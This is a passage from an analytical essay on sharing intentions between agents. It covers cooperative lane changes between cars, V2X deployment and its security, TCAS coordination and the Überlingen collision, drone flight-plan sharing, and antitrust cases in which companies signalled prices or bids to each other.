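| Road and vehicles per km per lane | Constant speed: succeeded | Constant speed: failed | Shared plans: succeeded | Shared plans: failed |
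|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, 15 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Clear road, 25 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Blocked lane, 15 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Blocked lane, 25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The improvement comes mainly from fewer failed attempts. On the clear road with 15 vehicles, failures fell by 77% but successful lane changes rose by only 7%. The 41% success rate doesn't match the counts of 5.1 successes and 5.2 failures, which give a rate of about 50%, so the gain in heavier traffic may be nearer 30 percentage points than 38. With the blocked lane, the counts match the reported rates, and the success rate rose from 47% to 79%.

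A larger problem is that the study compares nearly exact forecasts with very simple ones. In the intent-sharing runs, cars calculated the path of every vehicle up to 500 metres ahead using the same formulas that moved the simulated traffic, rather than reading plans from messages, so their forecasts were close to exact. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe exact knowledge of all paths as an upper bound, and limited it only to save computing time. The other runs used about the simplest predictor there is, and only for the nearest vehicles. Assuming constant acceleration instead made little difference, but the researchers did not test a modern predictor trained on traffic data. Such a predictor might achieve much of the gain without intent messages, but how much is unknown.

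A failed attempt in this study is a lane change that the car abandoned or replaced with another, perhaps after a neighbouring car had slowed down unnecessarily, not a crash. The study is therefore evidence that shared plans make cooperation smoother, but it provides little evidence of how many accidents they would prevent.

### State sharing and the state of deployment

The larger trials and the crash estimates concern state sharing. In the Safety Pilot of 2012–2013, the US government put about 2,800 vehicles with short-range radios on ordinary roads. The federal road safety agency's evaluation, NHTSA (2015), covered 127 people who drove cars with built-in systems for six months each and 293 who drove cars with add-on devices for a year each. The systems gave valid warnings of possible crashes in real traffic, but they also gave too many nuisance warnings because they could not always tell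 an imminent threat from normal driving. The evaluation measured capability, side effects and drivers' acceptance, and was not designed to count prevented crashes.

*Mathematical Models Forecast Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Enhanced Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (US Department of Transportation, 2024) summarizes a model based on crash statistics from Japan, Germany and the United States. The model assumes that every car has driver assistance. It forecasts that driver assistance combined with V2X radios would "address" 88% of crashes between vehicles fifteen years after a mass introduction of the radios, and 98% after thirty years. "Address" presumably means that the system could have helped, not necessarily that it would have prevented the crash.

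The same model includes sensor-data sharing, in which a car or roadside unit passes on what its cameras and radar detect. This can reveal pedestrians and cars that have no radio. Sensor-data sharing adds some benefit in each of the thirty years, though the basic position-and-speed messages eventually cover almost all crashes between vehicles. The messages in the model don't include planned paths, so its percentages can't be credited to intent sharing.

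The services listed in USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) do not include cars exchanging planned paths. The $60 million federal programme it describes is funding sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Texas and Utah held their readiness demonstrations in July and August, and Arizona planned its own for later in the year. Carmakers' own vehicles took part in the demonstrations, which included green lights for emergency vehicles and warnings about red lights and pedestrians. The department was still inviting proposals for small prototypes involving automated cars that cooperate with each other, offering up to $5 million in total.

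In Europe, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* still described ETSI's manoeuvre standard as "ongoing" in January 2026. Researchers have nevertheless used manoeuvre coordination messages, as in *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025).

### When a car lies or makes a mistake

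Under J3186, each car digitally signs every message using the IEEE 1609.2 security standard. The receiver checks the signature with a public key from the sender's certificate. A valid signature shows that a certified device sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but the content may still be false.

A permanent certificate would let anyone with a receiver track a car, so cars sign messages with short-lived pseudonym certificates and switch between them. This protects drivers but makes it harder to tell that several false messages came from one car. Monteuuis and colleagues describe an attacker who uses several pseudonyms to send both the request and the response, inventing a manoeuvre between cars that don't exist. In another attack they describe, a car privately asks two others to move into the same place at the same time.

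Researchers identified 16 attacks on J3186 and rated eight of them high-risk. Most need no special equipment. However, attackers expose their certificates with every message, and other cars can check those messages for contradictions. They can compare a declared manoeuvre with the sender's later position and speed messages, check on a map that the lane exists, or use a camera to see whether the car is there. A car that finds a contradiction can report it to the authorities. In 2022, ETSI's draft standard for detecting misbehaviour specified such checks for state messages and hazard warnings, but not yet for manoeuvre messages.

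Honest mistakes produce the same contradictions, for example when a driver brakes harder than usual. In either case the receiver may find out too late. In Deng and colleagues' merge, if the other car is 87 metres away and declares that it will hold its speed, the waiting car can still stop short of the zone for about 1.6 seconds after it pulls out. The other car can cause a conflict only if it starts to accelerate within the first 1.3 seconds, because otherwise it can't arrive early enough. If it starts at 1.3 seconds, the waiting car has 0.3 seconds to notice, or about three state messages. By then the other car is only 0.9 metres per second faster than it declared, which is about twice the variation in the cruise control at Mcity.

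At 76 metres the waiting car has no such protection. The other car can cause a conflict by accelerating as late as 3.1 seconds after the start, when the waiting car is already in the zone. Extra distance therefore protects the waiting car better than comparing declared and observed paths, which is more useful for identifying an unreliable car afterwards.

A car can also mislead others while staying within its declared limits. If it plans to hold its speed but declares that it may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, a car waiting for a gap at 87 metres will keep waiting. Comparing each declaration with what the car then did would not catch this. An overseer would have to notice that a car's declared limits were regularly much wider than its driving required.

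### Priority for some cars over others

A fleet could use the same freedom to favour its own members, like the taxi company whose cars yield only to each other. Its cars could declare narrow limits when that helps a fellow member and wide ones otherwise, or accept requests from members and refuse everyone else's. J3186 allows a car to refuse requests and to address its own to a single vehicle or a chosen group. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest a check for cars that keep declining requests, but it covers only one car's behaviour over a few seconds or its treatment of one requester. Changing pseudonyms would make a pattern across a whole fleet even harder to detect.

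*Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) uses manoeuvre messages to give buses and ambulances priority, which a road authority could approve openly. Designers can also build in protection for other drivers. In *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025), a central planner chooses the order in which connected cars cross or merge, but it must not endanger or disadvantage human-driven vehicles. The merge and lane-change studies do not measure the delay to vehicles outside the exchange, so we can't tell from them whether a private fleet would gain much by favouring itself, or how much others would lose.

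## The operating record of aircraft that coordinate their moves

Since the 1990s, airliners have exchanged a simple kind of intent message through TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which advises crews to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. International rules require such a system on aircraft with more than 19 seats or weighing more than 5,700 kilograms. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS II as the last of three layers of protection, after route and altitude planning and air traffic controllers' instructions. It works independently of the controllers, so a mistake on the ground does not disable it.

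### One encounter, step by step

Suppose airliners A and B are flying towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots (about 890 km/h). Once a second, A's system sends a radio query, and B's transponder replies with B's altitude. A's system works out the distance from the delay of the reply, then divides it by the closing speed to get the time left. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, a first alert typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and an instruction 15 to 35 seconds before. The longer times apply at high altitude, where A and B, closing at 960 knots, would be 12.8 nautical miles apart when their crews hear "Traffic, traffic" and 9.3 when the first instruction comes. The first alert only prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in response to it.

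The system selects the instruction, called a resolution advisory, in two steps. It first projects a climb and a descent and picks whichever leaves more vertical distance from B (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). Both projections assume that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. Over 35 seconds, that moves a level aircraft by about 700 feet. The system then picks the gentlest advisory in the chosen direction that still gives a minimum separation, 400 feet in Kuchar and Drumm's example. If A is already climbing, "don't descend" may be enough.

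Suppose A's system selects a climb. It sends B's system a message meaning "do not pass above me", and B's system must then select a downward advisory, though it determines the strength itself. In ICAO's Annex 10, the international standard, this prohibition takes up two bits of a 112-bit transmission. A's system repeats it at least once a second while the advisory lasts, and B's system records it without replying. EUROCONTROL remarks that the usual term, "coordination", wrongly suggests negotiation, when the exchange is "merely a straightforward announcement of intent". "Merely" slightly understates the exchange, because B's system has to comply.

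Usually one system detects the threat slightly before the other and selects its advisory first. Occasionally both select at the same moment, and both may choose a climb. The tie-break from the two-aircraft game then applies. The aircraft with the higher radio address reverses its advisory, as early as the next one-second cycle, and the other keeps its own.

A reversal can also happen when the encounter changes, for example if B climbs despite its advisory. According to the introduction to TCAS II by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, when both aircraft have the system, only the one with the lower address can start such a reversal, and only once per encounter. Pilots should respond to it within two and a half seconds.

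The system shares very little about intentions. It does not receive the autopilot's selected altitude, so an aircraft climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another can trigger an advisory even though it is about to level off. Most advisories occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, and crews often regard them as a nuisance. Kuchar and Drumm thought sending the planned level-off altitude would greatly improve the choice of advisory. Airbus has instead added a function to some aircraft that slows the climb or descent after the first alert, so that the aircraft does not appear to be on a collision course and no new message is needed.

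### Why the safety figures come from models

Katz and colleagues estimate that mid-air collisions involving jet transports currently occur about once per 650 million flight hours. At roughly 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one every nine years. A system that reduced the risk by a further 20% would lengthen the average interval to about eleven years, and nobody could distinguish that improvement from chance within a working lifetime.

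The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, while traffic has grown eightfold. But controllers' radar, transponders, training and procedures improved over the same period, and the first commercial TCAS units didn't fly until 1990. The long-run record therefore doesn't show how much TCAS contributed.

Researchers use encounter models to estimate how much the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) contributes to safety. At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Kuchar, Drumm and their colleagues extract close encounters from thousands of hours of radar data and record how often each combination of speed, direction and vertical movement occurs. A program then draws new encounters at random from these distributions and simulates each one twice, with and without TCAS. The simulation uses the certified software from real units, along with models of pilots' reactions and sensor errors.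 It counts near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the number with TCAS divided by the number without it, so a lower figure is better. Because the count includes near collisions that TCAS causes, the ratio measures the system's net effect.

| Source | Case | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | One aircraft has TCAS | About 12% |
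| Katz and colleagues | Both have it and both crews respond | About 1.6% |
| Kuchar and Drumm | Both have it and both crews respond | About 2% |
| Kuchar and Drumm | Both have it, one crew does not respond | 23% |
| EUROCONTROL | Decision logic of the current version alone | 4.9% |

The estimates vary, as expected given their different traffic models and assumptions, but in all of them TCAS removes most of the risk when crews follow it. Using Kuchar and Drumm's figures, if one crew fails to respond in a tenth of encounters, the average risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.23, or about 4%, twice the ratio with full compliance.

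Monitoring of real flights suggests that a tenth is optimistic. Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% of the responses to climb advisories were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary, which is more likely at American airports because visual procedures are common there. In a later European radar study reported by EUROCONTROL, crews were correctly following 55% of initial advisories after 8 seconds. The two studies used different criteria, so they don't show that compliance improved.

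A newer system, ACAS Xa, is gradually entering service alongside TCAS II. It replaces TCAS II's many hand-written rules with a table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. Its designers calculated the scores by working backwards from a possible collision, with a large penalty for colliding and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Messages between aircraft work as they do in TCAS II, so the two systems can coordinate.

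*Proposal for Amendment ACAS X*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, estimates, also from simulation, that ACAS Xa would cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with the current TCAS II. In a European validation study, the improvement was 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% when one pilot did not. Across 12 million simulated flight hours, the number of advisories fell from 1,624 to 638. TCAS II still did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, though by much less than the overall gain.

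The reduction in alerts may be as valuable as the better logic, because crews who hear fewer unnecessary advisories have less reason to ignore the next one. The simulations don't test this, because pilot behaviour is an input to them.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona were both flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both had TCAS, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, says that the company running Swiss air traffic control had for years tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. The controller was also guiding an airliner towards Friedrichshafen on another radio frequency.

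The report's appendices, which open with a *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include a timeline of the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller instructs the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | | Crew begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: descend. Crew follows | TCAS: climb. Crew continues to descend |
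| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich | |
| 8 | | TCAS: increase climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The two systems had coordinated compatible moves. In a statement attached to the report, Switzerland said a simulation showed that the initial advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Tupolev's crew noticed that the system's advisory contradicted the controller's instruction. The cockpit recorder picked up one pilot saying "It says 'climb'" and another saying "He is guiding us down", and the crew followed the controller.

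The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against its advisory. It also blamed international and national regulations and the manufacturer's and airlines' instructions, which were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew did not simply disobey.

Russia disagreed with parts of this account. It stressed that the controller had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was at their ten o'clock. It also argued that the crew could not follow the climb advisory once they were at 35,500 feet and had been told of traffic above them. These points help explain why the crew did not change course later, but the controller gave the false position about 16 seconds after the climb advisory, so it can't explain why they ignored the advisory at first. Russia added that the Boeing's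 crew could have avoided the collision because they heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev on the same frequency. To do so, they would have had to work out within seconds that the Tupolev's crew was disobeying its advisory, and then disobey their own.

### Why the systems did not reverse

TCAS could reverse its advisories when an encounter went wrong, but it did not do so here. Kuchar and Drumm trace this to the conditions for a reversal. Only the Tupolev's system could start one, because that aircraft had the lower address. The system calculated the Tupolev's path as if it were about to follow its climb advisory, which would have taken the two aircraft safely past each other. Until the final seconds, its projection therefore showed no need for a reversal, even though the Tupolev was descending.

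Having the lower address would probably not have helped the Boeing's system, because the software blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, and these two stayed that close as they descended together.

The messages between the aircraft were also wrong. By design, the Tupolev's system repeated once a second that its aircraft intended to pass above the Boeing, while the crew intended to descend. The message described what the system had advised, but the crew controlled the aircraft and had a different plan. Like ETSI's car with a position error, the Tupolev sent false information about itself without anyone lying.

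Überlingen was one of ten cases European researchers identified in which a crew flew against its advisory, the collision-avoidance system did not reverse the advisory, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. They estimated that such situations arose more than fifty times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there every four years. In Japan, two airliners narrowly missed each other in 2001 after a pilot manoeuvred against an advisory.

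The current version of TCAS II, 7.1, corrects the fault. It compares the aircraft's recent movement with its advisory and, if the two don't match, projects the actual movement instead of the advised one. It also drops the 100-foot condition in such cases. In simulations of encounters where one crew did not follow its advisory, the change increased separation in 92% of the cases it affected. It prevented a near mid-air collision in 22% of them and caused one in 2%. With the new logic, the systems over Überlingen would have reversed whichever aircraft had the lower address.

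### An overseer outside the channel

The controller had authority over both aircraft but could not see the moves their systems had coordinated. He first told the Tupolev to descend seven seconds before the advisories, so even instant access to the systems' messages could not have prevented that instruction. He repeated it seven seconds after the advisories, when the messages would have shown him that he was ordering the Tupolev into the Boeing's path. The Boeing's crew did not report its descent until 23 seconds after the advisory, 13 seconds before the collision.

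TCAS, in turn, could not take account of the controller's instruction. It selected a climb for the Tupolev two seconds after the crew had begun to descend. If the systems had received the instruction as data, they could have selected a descent for the Tupolev and a climb for the Boeing.

An overseer who can give orders but cannot see an agreement may therefore make things worse by intervening. One remedy is to show the overseer the agreement. Another, which aviation mainly relies on, is to suspend the overseer's authority while the agreement is in force.

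Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. If a controller's instruction conflicts with the advisory, they reply "Unable, TCAS RA". As soon as they have time, they must report any advisory that takes them off their cleared path. From then until they say the conflict is over, the controller must not try to change their flight path and is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. In the European Union, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* sets common operating procedures for collision avoidance.

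This order of authority makes sense because TCAS updates every second, while a ground radar takes 4 to 10 seconds and a spoken instruction adds several more. But the rule works only if crews follow it, and the European compliance figure of 55% comes from a study published two decades after Überlingen. Airbus partly addresses this with an autopilot that flies the advisory itself. In September 2021, about a third of its A320-family aircraft and A330s had this function enabled.

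Some countries also send advisories directly to controllers' screens. The aircraft transmits a report when an advisory is issued, and a ground station picks it up. EUROCONTROL lists several weaknesses of this downlink:

- The display can lag by several seconds, and the advisory may have changed in the meantime.
- Some displays show only that there is an advisory, and not whether the crew is to climb or descend.
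- TCAS II and ACAS Xa use the same bits of the report for different things, so the ground system must know which one sent it.

ICAO has not published procedures for using the downlink, and pilots must still report by radio. At Überlingen, a delay of several seconds would have used up most or all of the time before the controller repeated his instruction. A display of the downlinked advisories would have helped him only if it was fast and showed whether each aircraft had been told to climb or descend. Analysts can use the recorded reports more dependably in later investigations, to see which advisories the aircraft received and check how the crews responded. Lincoln Laboratory's compliance figures for Boston come from these reports.

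### Drones that file their plans before take-off

Drone operators can coordinate much earlier. Under the industry standard ASTM F3548, an operator's service provider describes a planned flight as an "operational intent", which is one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time. The provider uses a shared index to find other providers with flights planned nearby, gets the details directly from them, and checks for overlaps.

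Suppose one drone has reserved the air above a street from 12:00 to 12:04, and a second operator wants the same block from 12:03 to 12:08. The plans overlap for a minute, so the second operator can wait until 12:04 or choose another route. The index also guards against two operators filing at once, because it accepts a new plan only if the provider shows that it has the current version of the surrounding plans.

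During the flight, the provider compares the drone's position with its reserved blocks. If the drone strays outside them, the provider marks the flight as nonconforming and alerts the other providers affected. If the drone can't return to its plan, the provider shares a new set of blocks where it may be. This check is meant to detect the problem that caused TCAS to fail over Überlingen, a difference between the announced plan and the actual movement. TCAS now makes a similar comparison in the last seconds before a possible collision, but a drone's provider can make it throughout the flight and share the result.

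In July 2024, the FAA authorised two competing delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without observers watching the drones. The companies keep their flights apart by sharing plans through drone traffic management services. This shows that rivals will exchange flight plans when both need the same airspace. Collisions are so rare, however, that a few companies operating in one area make far too few flights to measure a collision rate.

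In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would replace much of the current system of case-by-case approvals and require operators to coordinate their plans and monitor whether flights follow them. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

Reserving airspace can also give operators a reason to exaggerate their needs. If the first plan filed takes precedence, a delivery company could reserve larger blocks than it needs, or for longer, leaving less room for a competitor. Its drones would still pass the conformance check, just as a car that declares unnecessarily wide limits stays within them.

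### Agents that all want to avoid the collision

As in the two-aircraft game, neither crew in a TCAS encounter gains from a false message. Drone operators compete for airspace, but none wants to lose a drone. The record therefore shows that short, standard intent messages work well between agents with the same goal, though they can fail when a crew follows other instructions. It can't show how such messages would perform between agents that gain by deceiving each other or by colluding against others.

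TCAS is not built to resist deception. It measures the distance to another aircraft from the timing of a radio reply, but it depends on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Military pilots use this when they have to approach an airliner unseen, for instance because of a suspected hijacking. EUROCONTROL's guidance is to switch off all civil transponder modes well outside TCAS range. If the fighter is meant to be seen, its pilot switches off only the altitude reports, so TCAS can alert the airliner's crew to the fighter but can't advise them to climb or descend.

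## Competition cases in which companies announced their plans

Around 1990, according to the US Department of Justice, eight US airlines exchanged plans for fares at their passengers' expense, whereas the collision warnings that airliners exchange benefit everyone on board. In this case and several others, companies told each other about future prices or purchases, and an authority responded by changing what information they could share through the channel they had used.

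### Fares that nobody could buy yet

The airlines jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which collected their fare changes at least once every working day and sent them to all the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, the day it would go on sale, or a last ticket date, the day its sale would end, but neither date was binding.

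The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how airlines used first ticket dates to negotiate fares. An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date in the future. Rivals that agreed filed the same fares for the same date, and those that wanted something else filed a counter-proposal. If the airlines hadn't settled by that date, they moved it back. A Continental employee wrote that an increase could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

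An airline could post a higher future fare to find out whether its rivals would follow. Passengers could not buy at that fare yet, so the airline did not risk losing sales, as it would have by raising its price alone.

Airlines could also use fares on one route to bargain over fares on another. In April 1989 American offered discounts on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago, and Delta then offered the same discounts on all its flights there. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same low fares between Delta's hubs in Dallas and Atlanta, with the same last ticket date and footnote code. American used the shared code to signal that it would withdraw the Atlanta fares if Delta restricted its Chicago ones. A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discounts, American withdrew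 the Atlanta fares, and a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago went up by as much as $138 for many travellers.

The department counted more than fifty such agreements, affecting hundreds of routes. Its economic expert estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. No court tested that figure, because the airlines settled without a trial and without admitting anything.

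The evidence is stronger that passengers got little from the ticket dates. The dates were wrong 54% of the time. In 28% of cases a fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its stated end date, and in 13% the airline withdrew it early. Travel agents and airlines received data from the same source, but the agents' screens showed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes, while the airlines ran programs that sorted every change by date and code. As a result, only the airlines could follow what they were communicating to each other through the data.

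United and USAir settled when the department filed the case in December 1992, and the other six airlines and ATP agreed to similar terms in March 1994. For ten years:

- Airlines could not publish first ticket dates, so every fare they listed had to be on sale already.
- They could publish a last ticket date only for a sale that they advertised to the public, or to match another airline's offer.
- They could not use codes that linked fares on different routes, attach empty or duplicate footnotes, or file a fare solely to send a message.
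- ATP could not show airlines a fare change before it reached the reservation systems.

The third rule shows how hard it is to close a channel that also has honest uses. The department expected the airlines to look for substitutes, such as putting a rival's initials in a fare code, or listing a higher fare beside an identical lower one and waiting for others to do the same. An airline could still put a higher fare into effect and withdraw it if no rival followed, but it would lose passengers in the meantime. Airlines could also still say that rising costs would push fares up, if they gave no amounts, dates or routes.

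It is doubtful that the settlement lowered fares. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have coordinated less while they were being investigated and then found other ways to do it, though fuel costs, demand and new competitors also affect fares.

### Bids whose last digits named a market

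The last few digits of an auction bid can be cheap talk, although the bid as a whole is not, because it is an offer to pay. From August 1996 to January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licences for mobile services, three in each of 493 markets. Bidding on all the licences stayed open until a round passed without a new bid, and after each round everyone could see who had bid what. Bidders chose their own amounts in whole dollars, often in the millions, so changing the last three digits cost them almost nothing.

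Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, reconstruct a fight between US West and McLeod over Rochester, Minnesota. In round 59 US West bid $875,000 for Rochester and $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder. The last three digits of the Waterloo bid were Rochester's market number. McLeod had to raise its earlier bid by $58,000 to retake Waterloo, and it bid for Rochester again. US West then bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for Marshalltown, another licence McLeod held. McLeod retook Marshalltown and stopped bidding for Rochester.

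Only six of the 153 bidders regularly sent signals like this or retaliated without a code, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks open to all companies, they paid $2.50 per person covered, 42% less than the $4.34 other bidders paid. They still paid significantly less after Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets.

Yet prices were not noticeably lower on the licences that bidders won after signalling. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the signals may have worked anyway, because bidders probably signalled where competition was fiercest, which would have raised prices there. The threat of retaliation could also have kept rivals away from other licences without any signalling. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the harm hard to measure. The six bidders may have paid less for reasons unrelated to their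 signals. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the matter, call their evidence of intent circumstantial.

In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against one bidder, Mercury PCS, for putting the FCC's market numbers at the end of its bids. In later auctions, bidders picked from nine preset increases instead of typing an amount, so they could no longer choose the final digits. They could still identify any of the 493 markets with three bids, because nine choices made three times give 729 combinations. However, they would have to agree on a code beforehand, whereas everyone already knew the market numbers.

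The new form did not stop companies from retaliating. A company that is outbid on a licence it was winning, just after it bid on one a rival wants, may understand why without a coded message. For its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, the FCC also hid bidders' identities until bidding closed, which makes it harder for companies to know whom to punish.

### Rounds of announced increases in container shipping

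Between 2009 and 2015, container lines announced "general rate increases" on their websites and in the press, typically three to five weeks before the increases were due to take effect. Each announcement gave a route, a date and an amount per container unit. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) lists one round of announcements for the route from the Far East to Europe. On 26 September 2012, two lines announced increases of $525 and $505 from 1 November. Nine more lines had announced increases by 2 October, and by 25 October all fourteen had announced increases of between $500 and $550 from the same date.

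The routes the Commission studied had 7 to 12 such rounds a year. The lines never announced a decrease, although prices were often falling. Some postponed or changed an increase after seeing what the others had announced. The Commission was concerned that a line could use an announcement to test whether rivals would support an increase, and cancel the increase without losing customers if they did not.

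These announcements were of little use to customers. Customers could not work out the price of a shipment from an increase of $500, so they could not compare shipping lines, and a line could still change its plans. The shipping lines argued that the announcements were an efficient way to inform customers, especially new ones. The Commission replied that announcing only price increases was an odd way to attract new business.

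The lines did not admit wrongdoing. They promised, from December 2016 to December 2019, to stop announcing bare increases. A line that still wanted to announce a price had to meet three conditions:

- It had to state the five main parts of the price, such as the base rate and the fuel charge, which together made up about 90% of the total.
- It could announce the price no more than 31 days before it took effect.
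- It could charge less than the announced price, but not more.

The time limit was the mildest of these conditions. In the 2012 round, seven of the fourteen announcements came within 31 days of 1 November and would have met it. Requiring a line to state a usable price and honour it as a maximum was a larger change, because customers could then rely on the announced price.

A maximum price commits a seller only if it is close to what the seller charges. If the going rate is $1,000 and a shipping line publishes a maximum of $2,000, it has promised customers nothing of value. One association of shippers warned that published prices in the industry were already far above actual ones, and that the new announcements might still help the lines coordinate. The Commission answered that most lines did not publish full prices and were unlikely to start doing so to collude.

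The legal basis of the case was also open to question. The Commission found no evidence of an agreement between the lines, and a decision based on commitments does not establish whether anyone broke the law. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* cites the earlier *Woodpulp* case law, which requires evidence of collusion beyond the publication of pricing intentions. One of the chambers' barristers had acted for a shipping line in the container shipping case.

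Freight rates can't show whether the commitments worked, because the fourteen lines changed too much for anyone to attribute a rise or fall in prices to the new form of announcement. By the end of 2018, Hanjin had gone bankrupt, Maersk had bought Hamburg Süd, Hapag-Lloyd had merged with UASC, and MOL and NYK had combined their container businesses.

### When current prices become visible

The airline and shipping remedies left companies free to publish what they charge now. That is state sharing, and it can raise prices too.

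In 1993 Denmark's competition authority, hoping to strengthen competition, began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for these grades rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that neither rising demand nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. Sellers had previously given discounts in private. Once the authority published them, a company could see when a rival had undercut it, and this faster detection helps high prices last. But the study mainly compared the same markets before and after publication, so some other change at the same time could account for part of the rise.

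Chile provides a better test because its government introduced a petrol price website in stages. This let Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, compare stations already on the site with those not yet on it. Disclosure raised stations' margins by roughly a tenth on average, and the effect was weaker where drivers searched more for prices. If the margin were 10% of the pump price, this increase would raise the price by only about 1%.

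Disclosure helped buyers in Israel, where the government required large supermarket chains to put their prices online from 2015. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, used several control groups for comparison and found that the chains' prices fell by 4–5%. Newspapers and television used the data to compare chains, and cheap chains cited the comparisons in their advertising, so even shoppers who never looked at the data benefited.

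The three results are consistent if the effect of the information depends on who uses it. Danish builders already knew what they had been quoted, so sellers learned more from the new figures than buyers did. Chilean drivers benefited where they checked the information, and in Israel, journalists and discount chains checked it for shoppers. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three markets, but the airline case supports it. Buyers and sellers could both technically use the fare database, but it was far more useful to the side with better programs.

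### RealPage and the data behind a recommended rent

The newest large case involves RealPage, a Texas company that is the largest US supplier of software for recommending rents. Landlords did not have to announce anything to each other. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products collected confidential data from landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used the data to recommend prices to competing landlords.

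Part of the alleged harm came from the design of the software. It calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' data, and could recommend a rent above the ceiling but not one below the floor. The department also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings. Landlords could expect rivals that used the same program to respond similarly, and this expectation partly replaces a message such as "I will raise my rent if you do".

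A judge approved the federal settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may generally use only the owner's own data and public information when it recommends a rent for a particular building. RealPage may still train the models behind those recommendations on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Even then, it can use rents to train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

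The delay makes the data much less useful for policing a high price. In the earlier pricing game, a seller with a monthly d of 0.95 keeps its price high if rivals would notice a cut after one month. If they needed twelve months, d over that period would be 0.95¹², or 0.54, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so the seller would undercut. The calculation applies only to cuts that rivals can't see sooner in other ways, so it doesn't cover a landlord that advertises a lower rent.

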